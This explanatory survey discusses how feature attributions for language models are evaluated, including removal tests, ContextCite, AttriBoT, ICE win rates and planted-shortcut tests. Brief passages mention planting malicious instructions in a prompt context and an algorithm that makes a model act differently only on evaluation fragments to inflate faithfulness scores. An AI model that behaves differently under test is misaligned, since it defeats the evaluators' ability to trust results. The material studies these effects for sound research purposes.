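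The area under a deletion curve is easy to misread. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, and interprets this to mean that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier no longer recognises the bird at all. That interpretation is exact only if the output stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A flat curve at 0.27 has the same area, even though deleting pixels has no effect. The name can also mislead, as when *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) calls such a curve an ROC curve although it involves no labels. Whether a larger deletion area is better depends on what is plotted. Huang and Chan plot how often the predicted class flips, so a larger area is better in their results.

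### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use single points on these curves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. If m is the probability of the model's original prediction, x the full text and r the highest-ranked words, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

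sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For method A's top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. For its top word alone, both are 0.4.

Because the result depends on how many words r contains, researchers usually average over several sizes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, following DeYoung and colleagues. These shares suit long documents better than short ones. In an 18-word sentence, 1 per cent and 5 per cent are both less than one word, so two of the five measurements depend on how the software rounds.

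The scores also depend on how far the probability can fall. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses normalised versions, which divide by the fall that a blank input causes. In the film example that fall is 0.8, so comprehensiveness for the top two words becomes 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Normalised sufficiency, for which higher is better, is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, also 0.75. The division makes prompts easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when a blank input hardly changes the prediction.

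### ContextCite and its two tests

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied removal to long contexts and free-form responses. The goal was to find the sentences that cause a model to make a statement, which can differ from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence caused the answer without supporting it.

The method has three steps:

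1. Delete a random subset of the context's sentences, with every subset equally likely, and re-score the original response. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
2. Convert each probability p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)). This turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.5 into 0 and 0.1 into −2.2.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution.

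Converting the probability p to a logit helps because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a long response, p is so small that the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

The linear fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. In one example, about Antarctic weather, the context had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 removals. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements. LASSO can give a useful answer if only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that often only a few did. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

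Their first test measures how much the response's log-probability drops when the k highest-ranked sentences are removed:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k)

This test checks only which sentences are at the top.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks all the attributions together. The experimenter makes new random removals and predicts each result by adding up the attributions of the sentences that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose sentences A, B and C have attributions of 2, 1 and 0:

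| Sentences kept | Predicted | Actual probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

The predictions put the top two rows in the wrong order and the rest in the right one, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. With just 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them first more than 95 per cent of the time. That result is valuable because it doesn't depend on a removal score.

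The LDS mostly tests attributions on heavily cut contexts. If every subset is equally likely, randomly removing sentences from a 98-sentence context nearly always leaves between 39 and 59. An attribution can predict the model's behaviour well when half the context is missing and still be wrong about the effect of removing one sentence from the full context.

### Cheaper leave-one-out, and what it misses

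Leave-one-out answers the question about one missing sentence directly, but it needs a run of the model for each sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Caching.** When the tenth sentence is missing, the model's calculations for the first nine are unchanged, so the software can reuse them. This saves about half the work in theory and made the process 1.6 times as fast in practice.
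- **Hierarchy.** The software removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, a paragraph's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
- **Proxy models.** A smaller model from the same family re-scores the large model's response. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, attributions from an 8-billion-parameter relative had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones, and those from a 1-billion-parameter relative 0.88.

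Together, AttriBoT's techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. To measure accuracy, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used exact leave-one-out to find the sentences with exceptionally large effects, then computed each fast method's average precision in ranking them. AttriBoT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than ContextCite, attention or gradients.

A small proxy model can still mislead. If the large model can answer without the context but the proxy can't, the proxy's attributions will overstate the context's influence on the large model. On HotpotQA, the fast versions kept more of their agreement with human-marked sentences than with the large model's own leave-one-out effects. A proxy can therefore match human labels well while losing accuracy about the large model.

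In their paper on sketching, Liaw and colleagues give each token a weight that can fall gradually from 1 to 0 in all the model's attention calculations. A weight of 0 has the same effect as removing the token. The target score is then a smooth function of the weights, so a Taylor series can approximate it. One pass of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the first-order term for every token. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions, and computes the few largest or most uncertain effects exactly.

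For an error of ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this rate. The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink fast enough. They did shrink over the four orders measured in the experiment, which used a single prompt with 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that exact leave-one-out may be faster with so few passages. The result matters for prompts with thousands of tokens, but they have not yet tested it on prompts that long.

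Neither approach fixes leave-one-out's failure to detect the influence of duplicated information. Suppose two documents say that a museum opens at nine, and a third says that mornings are busy. Removing either copy of the opening time changes the log-probability of the answer by 0, removing the third document lowers it by 0.1, and removing both copies lowers it by 3. Leave-one-out ranks the third document first, so its top two documents can include only one copy, and the top-2 drop is just 0.1.

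ContextCite's random removals remove both copies a quarter of the time, so with enough removals it credits both, and its top-2 drop is 3. AttriBoT's accuracy test would give ContextCite a lower score for this, because it uses exact leave-one-out effects as the ground truth. AttriBoT's advantage over ContextCite is therefore in estimating leave-one-out effects, which may not be what the user wants to know.

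### Soft removal

Deletion tests use only the ranking of the words by attribution score. Two attributions with the same ranking get the same area, even if one scores "clumsy" far above "slow" and the other scores it barely higher. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the scores themselves. These tests randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. A word with a higher score keeps more of its numbers in the sufficiency test and fewer in the comprehensiveness test.

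The version for language models that Huang and Chan examine keeps or removes whole embeddings. It requires scores between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. Keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise set it to zero.
2. Run the model on the result and record its probabilities for the next token.
3. Measure the Hellinger distance between these probabilities and the original ones.
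4. Measure the distance for an input in which every embedding is zero.

The Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is

H = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If H_keep is the distance when high-scoring words tend to stay, and H_zero is the distance for the all-zero input, then

Soft-NS = max(0, H_zero − H_keep) / H_zero

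For Soft-NC, the experimenter keeps each word with a probability of 1 minus its score, so that high-scoring words tend to disappear. If H_remove is the resulting distance,

Soft-NC = H_remove / H_zero

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. Their original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the important words gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the all-zero input gives 0.1 and 0.9. The distances of these last two distributions from the original are 0.32 and 0.63, so Soft-NS is about 0.49. Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NC can exceed 1 if removing some of the words changes the output more than removing all of them.

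Zhao and Aletras tested their soft measures by counting how often each one gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. On four classification datasets with BERT-like models, soft comprehensiveness averaged 0.53, against 0.39 for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency averaged 0.46, against 0.35. The soft versions did better, but their scores are still low, since choosing the winner at random would average 0.50. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, because a tie counts as a failure and the formulas turn every negative change into zero.

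### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan identified another flaw in Soft-NS. A method can raise its result simply by giving higher scores. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 keep 0.7 words on average. Doubling them keeps 1.4 words and usually leaves the output closer to the original, although the scores' ranking and proportions stay the same.

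Huang and Chan compared attribution methods on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B and found large differences. They included Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation, and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
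| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat Integrated Gradients because they kept over four times as many words. Across all eight methods tested, the number of words kept had a rank correlation of 0.83 with Soft-NS.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the new average equals a target share π. For scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.43. Squaring them lowers it to 0.27, and taking square roots raises it to 0.61. The ranking of the words by score never changes. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random removals for each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

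This works poorly for sparse attributions. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so if a method gives nine-tenths of the words a score of exactly zero, no power can keep more than a tenth of the words. To include ContextCite, an experimenter has to add a small number to its zero scores first, and that number affects the result.

With the correction, all eight attribution methods beat random scores on average sufficiency across five datasets, on both Llama and Mistral, another small open model. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.427 and the eight methods averaged 0.459 to 0.505. But on comprehensiveness, three of the methods did worse than random on Llama, and two did worse on Mistral.

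The averages on Llama also depend heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its scores range from 1.6 to 2.4, while those on the other four datasets are all below 0.9.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, all five datasets | Without BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.567 |
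| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |

Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth, while attention and Value Zeroing move from below random to the top. Grad-ELLM had another advantage, because Huang and Chan used whichever number of layers worked best for it on each dataset and model. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it is more faithful than the other methods.

Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task or because the methods misorder the most important words. Until someone finds out which, the tests give little support for using attribution to pick out a handful of words, which is its most common use.

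### Unnatural inputs

Every test so far feeds the model text that nobody would write. Deletion leaves broken sentences, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may also differ from natural text. In the first section, deletion made most film-review sentences look abnormal to an instruction-tuned Gemma model, so the score may fall partly because the text is damaged.

A developer could exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that detects whether an input is a whole text or one of the fragments the tests create, and changes the model's output only for the fragments. On a dataset of medical trials, it raised the comprehensiveness of random attributions from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. High comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that an attribution describes how the model treats normal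 text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh respond to this problem by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important words. They trained the editor to fill in blanks so that the text fits a given label. In the test, they blank out the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest and ask the editor to fill them in so that the text fits a different label. If the prediction of the model being explained doesn't change, they blank out another 10 per cent, up to a limit of 50 per cent. A better attribution should change the prediction with fewer tokens replaced.

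They used 200 texts from each of three datasets. For short film reviews, with one of the three editors, the average shares of tokens blanked out were:

| Method | Gemma trained on the task | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient size | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

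For the model trained on the task, simple methods clearly beat random, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did not. Integrated Gradients used only five steps, which may be too few for an accurate result. For the instruction-tuned model, the differences were smaller, and on a dataset of news articles no method consistently beat random.

Fluent replacement also made the results more consistent. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while deletion, masking and other simple removal operators produced rankings that differed from the editors' and from one another. This is a good reason to prefer fluent replacements for models without task-specific training.

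However, the editor adds evidence for another answer as well as removing a word's information. In "The film was fine", it could replace "film" with "disaster" and change the prediction, even if "film" had no influence on the original one. The test therefore partly measures which words could be replaced to change the prediction, not only which words the model used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the model's shortcuts, that it needs a lot of compute on long texts, and that they tested it only on classification. For open-ended responses, it isn't obvious what should take the place of the target label.

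### The advantage of methods built on removal

Some attribution methods remove text in the same way as the test used to score them. Leave-one-out ranks sentences by how much the log-probability drops when each is removed, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop if the test uses the same removal operator and target score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call it an oracle for that test. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS, because it is fitted to the effects of random removals and the LDS measures how well it predicts the effects of more of them.

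Other methods have this advantage less visibly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes AT2, which learns from random removals how much weight to give each attention head, a component that computes one set of attention weights. AT2 can then attribute new responses from attention alone. It performs about as well as methods that make new removals for each response, with a fraction of the computation. But both its training and its tests use removal effects as the measure of true influence.

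Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing should in theory be the best method in deletion and insertion tests that measure probability. This claim is too strong when the test removes more than one word, because measuring each word's effect separately misses any overlap between them, as the museum example shows. Their tests counted changed predictions instead of measuring probability. Value Zeroing had the best average deletion score on Llama, but attention had the best on Mistral.

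Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether a response would survive the deletion of a document should use a method that measures deletion, and such a method deserves its higher score on this test. The advantage becomes a problem when a researcher takes that score as evidence that removal-based methods better describe how the model processes the original prompt. A fairer comparison would score each method with a different removal operator from the one it used, and give every method the same number of model runs. The fluent-replacement test partly does this. Leave-one-out still beat random on both sets of film reviews in that test, so its success does not come entirely from being tested on its own operation.

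## How can the evaluation itself be tested?

Removal tests and proxy labels will produce a score for any set of numbers, including random ones. An evaluation deserves trust if it separates good attributions from random ones, detects an influence that the experimenter planted, and gives the same result when the experimenter changes a detail that shouldn't matter.

### Comparing an attribution with random words

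Removing words usually damages a text, whichever words they are. If the model's confidence drops by 0.6 when the top-ranked words disappear, that means little until the experimenter knows what happens when the same number of random words disappear. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built an evaluation around this comparison. (ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation.) It has four steps:

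1. Keep the 20 per cent of tokens that the attribution ranks highest, and delete or replace the rest.
2. Measure how much of the original prediction survives.
3. Do the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the attribution's tokens beat.

The measure in step 2 is called normalised score retention:

NSR = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

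Here s is the model's score for its original prediction. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text 0.50. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and those two words alone score 0.72. The NSR is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If that is higher than the NSR for 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent.

The p-value comes from the same count:

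p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

In the example this is 5/51, or about 0.10, so a 92 per cent win rate on a single text is not significant at the 5 per cent level, and convincing evidence has to come from many texts.

Using too few random sets can also cause a test to miss good attributions. Basu and Chakraborty correct for testing many texts at once with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, under which a text needs a smaller p-value to count as significant when fewer texts have small p-values. With 500 texts and 100 random sets for each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so at their settings either no texts are significant or at least 50 are (10 per cent). Their BERT results are consistent with this: no text was significant in 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset, and the shares in the other three were 11, 33 and 57 per cent.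 Some of those zeros may be due to the small number of random sets rather than poor attributions.

Another weakness of the formula is that its denominator is negative when the model is more confident in its prediction with an empty text than with the full text. The denominator is the same for every set of tokens from a given text, so it normally doesn't affect the win rate, but a negative one reverses the order of the sets. A model with a strong bias towards one answer could get win rates below 50 per cent this way.

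The case for a random baseline is still strong. Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with raw removal scores for ten large models, using steps of the models' written reasoning instead of words in a prompt. On film reviews, the chosen steps in Llama-70B's reasoning had a high comprehensiveness of 0.86, but they beat random steps only 20 per cent of the time. If a comprehensiveness above 0.5 or a win rate above 55 per cent counts as a pass, the two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only the raw score passed. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, but this imbalance suggests that raw scores are often high just because removing anything does damage.

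### Changing the removal operator

The main experiments covered seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: the sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2), the sentiment of long ones (IMDb), inference between two sentences (e-SNLI) and the topic of news stories (AG News). Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on 500 texts per dataset, using two removal operators. One deletes the unwanted tokens, and the other, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that give away the answer.

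These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 looks excellent under deletion but worse than random under infill, and this gap of 44 percentage points is by far the largest. On the three datasets of shorter texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 cases. Its average lead across all 21 was 4.6 points, or 2.7 points without the Llama 3.2 case. On IMDb, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, probably because deleting 80 per cent of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

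Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55 per cent as positive evidence. Switching operators moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold, and three of the five moved by less than 9 points. The choice of operator usually doesn't change the conclusion, but it occasionally reverses it, and an experimenter who uses only one operator can't tell when that has happened.

Other choices in the test's design affect the result as much. With five wordings of the same instruction, attention's win rate for GPT-2 on SST-2 ranged from 43 to 73 per cent. On German texts, it rose from 47 per cent when the test kept a tenth of the tokens to 67 per cent when it kept half. In a small trial on SST-2, the win rate was 13 per cent when tokens were replaced with an "unknown word" symbol and 60 per cent when they were deleted. Basu and Chakraborty left such symbols out of the main experiments because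 the symbols make models of this kind produce degenerate output. That is sensible, but it means that someone has to judge which variations are reasonable before checking whether the verdict holds across them.

The paper recommends reporting results from at least two operators and treating any gap between them as uncertainty. Agreement between two operators is better evidence than a result from one, though both can mislead in the same way. In the paper's example, infill turns the film review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than the version with words deleted.

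### Attributions that do worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50 per cent, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. An example from Llama 3.1 shows how this can happen. In "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient gave the most importance to the word "a", but keeping almost any other word preserves more of the prediction.

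However, nine of the 18 win rates are between 45 and 50 per cent. The paper's confidence interval for a win rate of 34 per cent is plus or minus 5.5 points, so these nine may be no worse than random. The clearest failure is the gradient method's win rate of 29.5 per cent for GPT-2 on e-SNLI. Attention's four results below 50 per cent under deletion also stayed below 50 per cent under infill, so the choice of operator is less likely to explain them.

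Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether attributions that do well on their test match human highlights. They measured the overlap between the top 20 per cent of tokens and the words people had marked in e-SNLI, then correlated this overlap with the win rate across texts. In GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, they had a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a strong link is unlikely in these models.

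Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related in other settings. GPT-2 was right on e-SNLI only 31 to 34 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and human highlights are a poor guide to what influences a model that can't do the task.

### Scoring the metrics

Researchers also test evaluation metrics directly, which Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call meta-evaluation. One approach takes pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and counts how often the metric prefers the better one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, named this share diagnosticity:

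D = P(the metric prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

They started from a contradiction. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked LIME's attribution best of four, and sufficiency ranked it worst. To find out which metrics to trust, they paired attributions from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients and Integrated Gradients with random scores, and assumed that the real attribution was the more faithful of each pair. These are the averages for BERT over three datasets:

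| Metric | Diagnosticity | Model runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 5 |
| Whether confidence rises as tokens return, least important first | 73% | 87 |
| Share of tokens to remove before the answer changes | 68% | 39 |
| Correlation of tokens' scores with their single effects | 67% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the answer | 8% | 1 |

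Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best among the metrics that need little compute. The metric that checks whether removing one token changes the answer had a diagnosticity of only 8 per cent, mostly because of ties. Removing one token rarely changes the answer, so the metric usually gives both attributions the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. If ties counted as half, its diagnosticity would be at most 54 per cent, which would still make it almost useless.

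Small differences in definition can change these results a lot. The 0.39 that Zhao and Aletras reported for ordinary comprehensiveness was also a diagnosticity score, but they used a normalised version of the metric. They found that diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a metric that does well on film reviews may do poorly on news.

The larger problem is the assumption that real attributions are better than random ones. Chan and colleagues proved that if a share ε of the pairs is in the wrong order, the error in the estimated diagnosticity is at most ε. They considered ε small because real methods use the model and random scores do not. The ICE results suggest that ε may not always be small. Suppose a metric ranks the truly better attribution higher 90 per cent of the time, but the random scores are better in 30 per cent of the pairs. Its measured diagnosticity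 is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 instead of 0.9.

ICE's win rate can't show how often this happens, because it is itself a removal score. And about a third of the "faithful" attributions in Chan and colleagues' pairs came from LIME and leave-one-out, which have a built-in advantage on removal metrics.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) avoid the assumption by changing what the model believes. Their test is for written explanations, not feature attributions, but the idea is useful for both. They make one copy of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another believe that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first copy but not to the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

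The metric that did best across four tasks and two models replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. Its diagnosticity ranged from 0.56 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and many of the other metrics were close to chance. CC-SHAP, which compares SHAP attributions for the answer with those for the explanation, scored 0.94 with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen on an analogy task when the explanation preceded the answer.

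Such a test depends on whether the edits to the model worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did so on the factual questions, but less than half the time on the analogies. The wild scores for CC-SHAP therefore come from the task where it is least certain which explanation is faithful.

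### Planting a signal and looking for it

An experimenter can plant a word that determines the answer and check whether the attribution method finds it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for classifiers. They inserted new tokens, absent from the original dataset, into some of its texts and set the labels of those texts to match. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

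They then trained one model on the altered data and another on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the planted signal. The first model was right almost 100 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. This comparison shows that the first model uses the labelled tokens, a check that ordinary proxy labels lack.

The results depended heavily on the model. For the short reviews in SST-2, the table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top (first for a single token, in the top two for a pair). An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time.

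| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, size | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average of entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 removals | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

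The first two rows use the same gradients. A token's gradient has hundreds of entries, some positive and some negative, which can cancel when averaged. Averaging them takes the method from nearly perfect to poor on BERT. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to a mask symbol raised its score on BERT from 0.29 to 0.71 for the single token. A paper that reports only "gradients" or "Integrated Gradients" omits details that can decide the result.

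Success on a single token also doesn't guarantee success on a pair. In an LSTM, the gradient's size finds a single planted token 95 per cent of the time but only about half of the tokens in an ordered pair, so a developer who tested only single tokens would overestimate the method.

### Texts stitched from different classes

*TextFocus* tests attributions without training a new model. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, stitch together sentences that a classifier labels correctly on their own, half from a target class and half from other classes. If the target class is "positive", the evidence for it should be in the positive sentences and the evidence against it in the others. The score is the share of attribution that falls where it should, after dividing each sentence's total by its length:

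score = (support in target sentences + opposition in other sentences) / all support and opposition

Suppose the positive sentence in a two-sentence text has 0.30 of support and 0.05 of opposition, and the negative sentence has 0.05 of support and 0.20 of opposition. The score is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. (This counts opposition by its size. The formula printed in the paper keeps it negative, which would let errors cancel and give this example a perfect 1.)

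As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network with random weights. Integrated Gradients scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.91 on the trained network, so the score depends on what the model has learned. Across three datasets, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.83 to 0.94 and LIME 0.85 to 0.90. Plain gradients, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and a gradient version of SHAP were all close to 0.5.

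Plain gradients score near chance here but nearly perfectly in the shortcut test on BERT. This is probably because *TextFocus* needs positive and negative scores. The size of a gradient can show that a word matters but not which answer it supports, so Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries instead. The averaged version also failed in the shortcut test.

A method can also score high with less precision than it would need to find a planted token. One that puts all its support on the word "the" in a positive sentence gets full marks, because the test only checks which sentence the support falls in. Mariotti and colleagues also caution that a positive review may contain some criticism, and that a sentence may lack any evidence for its label. They tested only classifiers but plan to extend the method to models that generate text.

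### What planting cannot show about ordinary text

Planted signals are usually strong, confined to one place and sufficient to decide the answer, whereas influence in ordinary text is often weak and spread over many words that repeat or modify one another. A method that finds a planted token which always means "positive" may therefore still misrank the words of a mixed review.

Even in a text with a planted signal, the experimenter knows only the planted words' influence. Accuracy near 100 per cent shows that the model follows the signal, but not how the rest of the text affects its confidence. The test therefore can't show whether the method ranked the other words correctly.

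Training on planted signals also produces a different model from the one a developer wants to explain, although Bastings and colleagues found that accuracy on the original test texts fell by less than 1 point. Invented tokens may also stand out because they are unusual. To reduce this problem for two-token signals, Bastings and colleagues inserted single planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

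For a model that generates text, an experimenter can plant a sentence in the prompt, as in the ContextCite test with malicious instructions, and keep only the prompts where the sentence changes the response. This avoids retraining the model, but the sample then contains only strong influences.

Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. A method that misses a single token that determines the answer should not be used to look for shortcuts in that model, whereas finding the token shows only that the method works in an easy case.

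### When attribution methods agree with each other

Researchers sometimes take agreement between several attribution methods as a sign that the methods are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on features inside a model rather than input words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures how active one feature is. The experiment used GPT-2 Small and film reviews from SST-2, and the autoencoder described the model's seventh layer with 32,768 features.

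Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict a review's sentiment from 116 of these features, and computed attributions for the probe. They then raised each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The three attribution methods agreed moderately or strongly about which features were important, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement with the measured effects was much weaker:

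| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of those with direction were.

The three methods agreed perfectly on a second, linear probe, because they reduce to the same formula for a linear function. Yet their shared ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction.

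Part of the mismatch arises because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words, and the probe and GPT-2 may use different features. An attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that SHAP misdescribes the probe, but good evidence that agreement between methods can't confirm a causal claim about the language model.

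Xie and Al-Moubayed also made known changes to the input, using 100 pairs of sentences that differ by one edit. In some pairs they deleted the only sentiment word, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful". They labelled the internal features whose activity changed and tested whether SHAP ranked them above randomly chosen ones. The ROC AUC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

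They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. The two edits also differ in position. The added clause comes at the end of the sentence, where the experiment reads the features, while a deleted word can come from anywhere. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs and 70 per cent of the insertion pairs, so most deletions did affect the model's output. The asymmetry is a reason to test both kinds of edit, but results from one small model can't show that attribution generally misses deletions.

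Two attribution methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Integrated Gradients and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.62 with each other, but each had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. If the true effects were the only thing the two rankings had in common, their correlation would be roughly 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.08. Noise in the measured effects could explain some of the difference between 0.08 and 0.62, but the methods also use the same probe, the same reference texts and much of the same mathematics.

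Disagreement is more useful, because it limits how good both methods can be. If two rankings have a correlation of ρ with each other, they can't both have a correlation with the truth above

√( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

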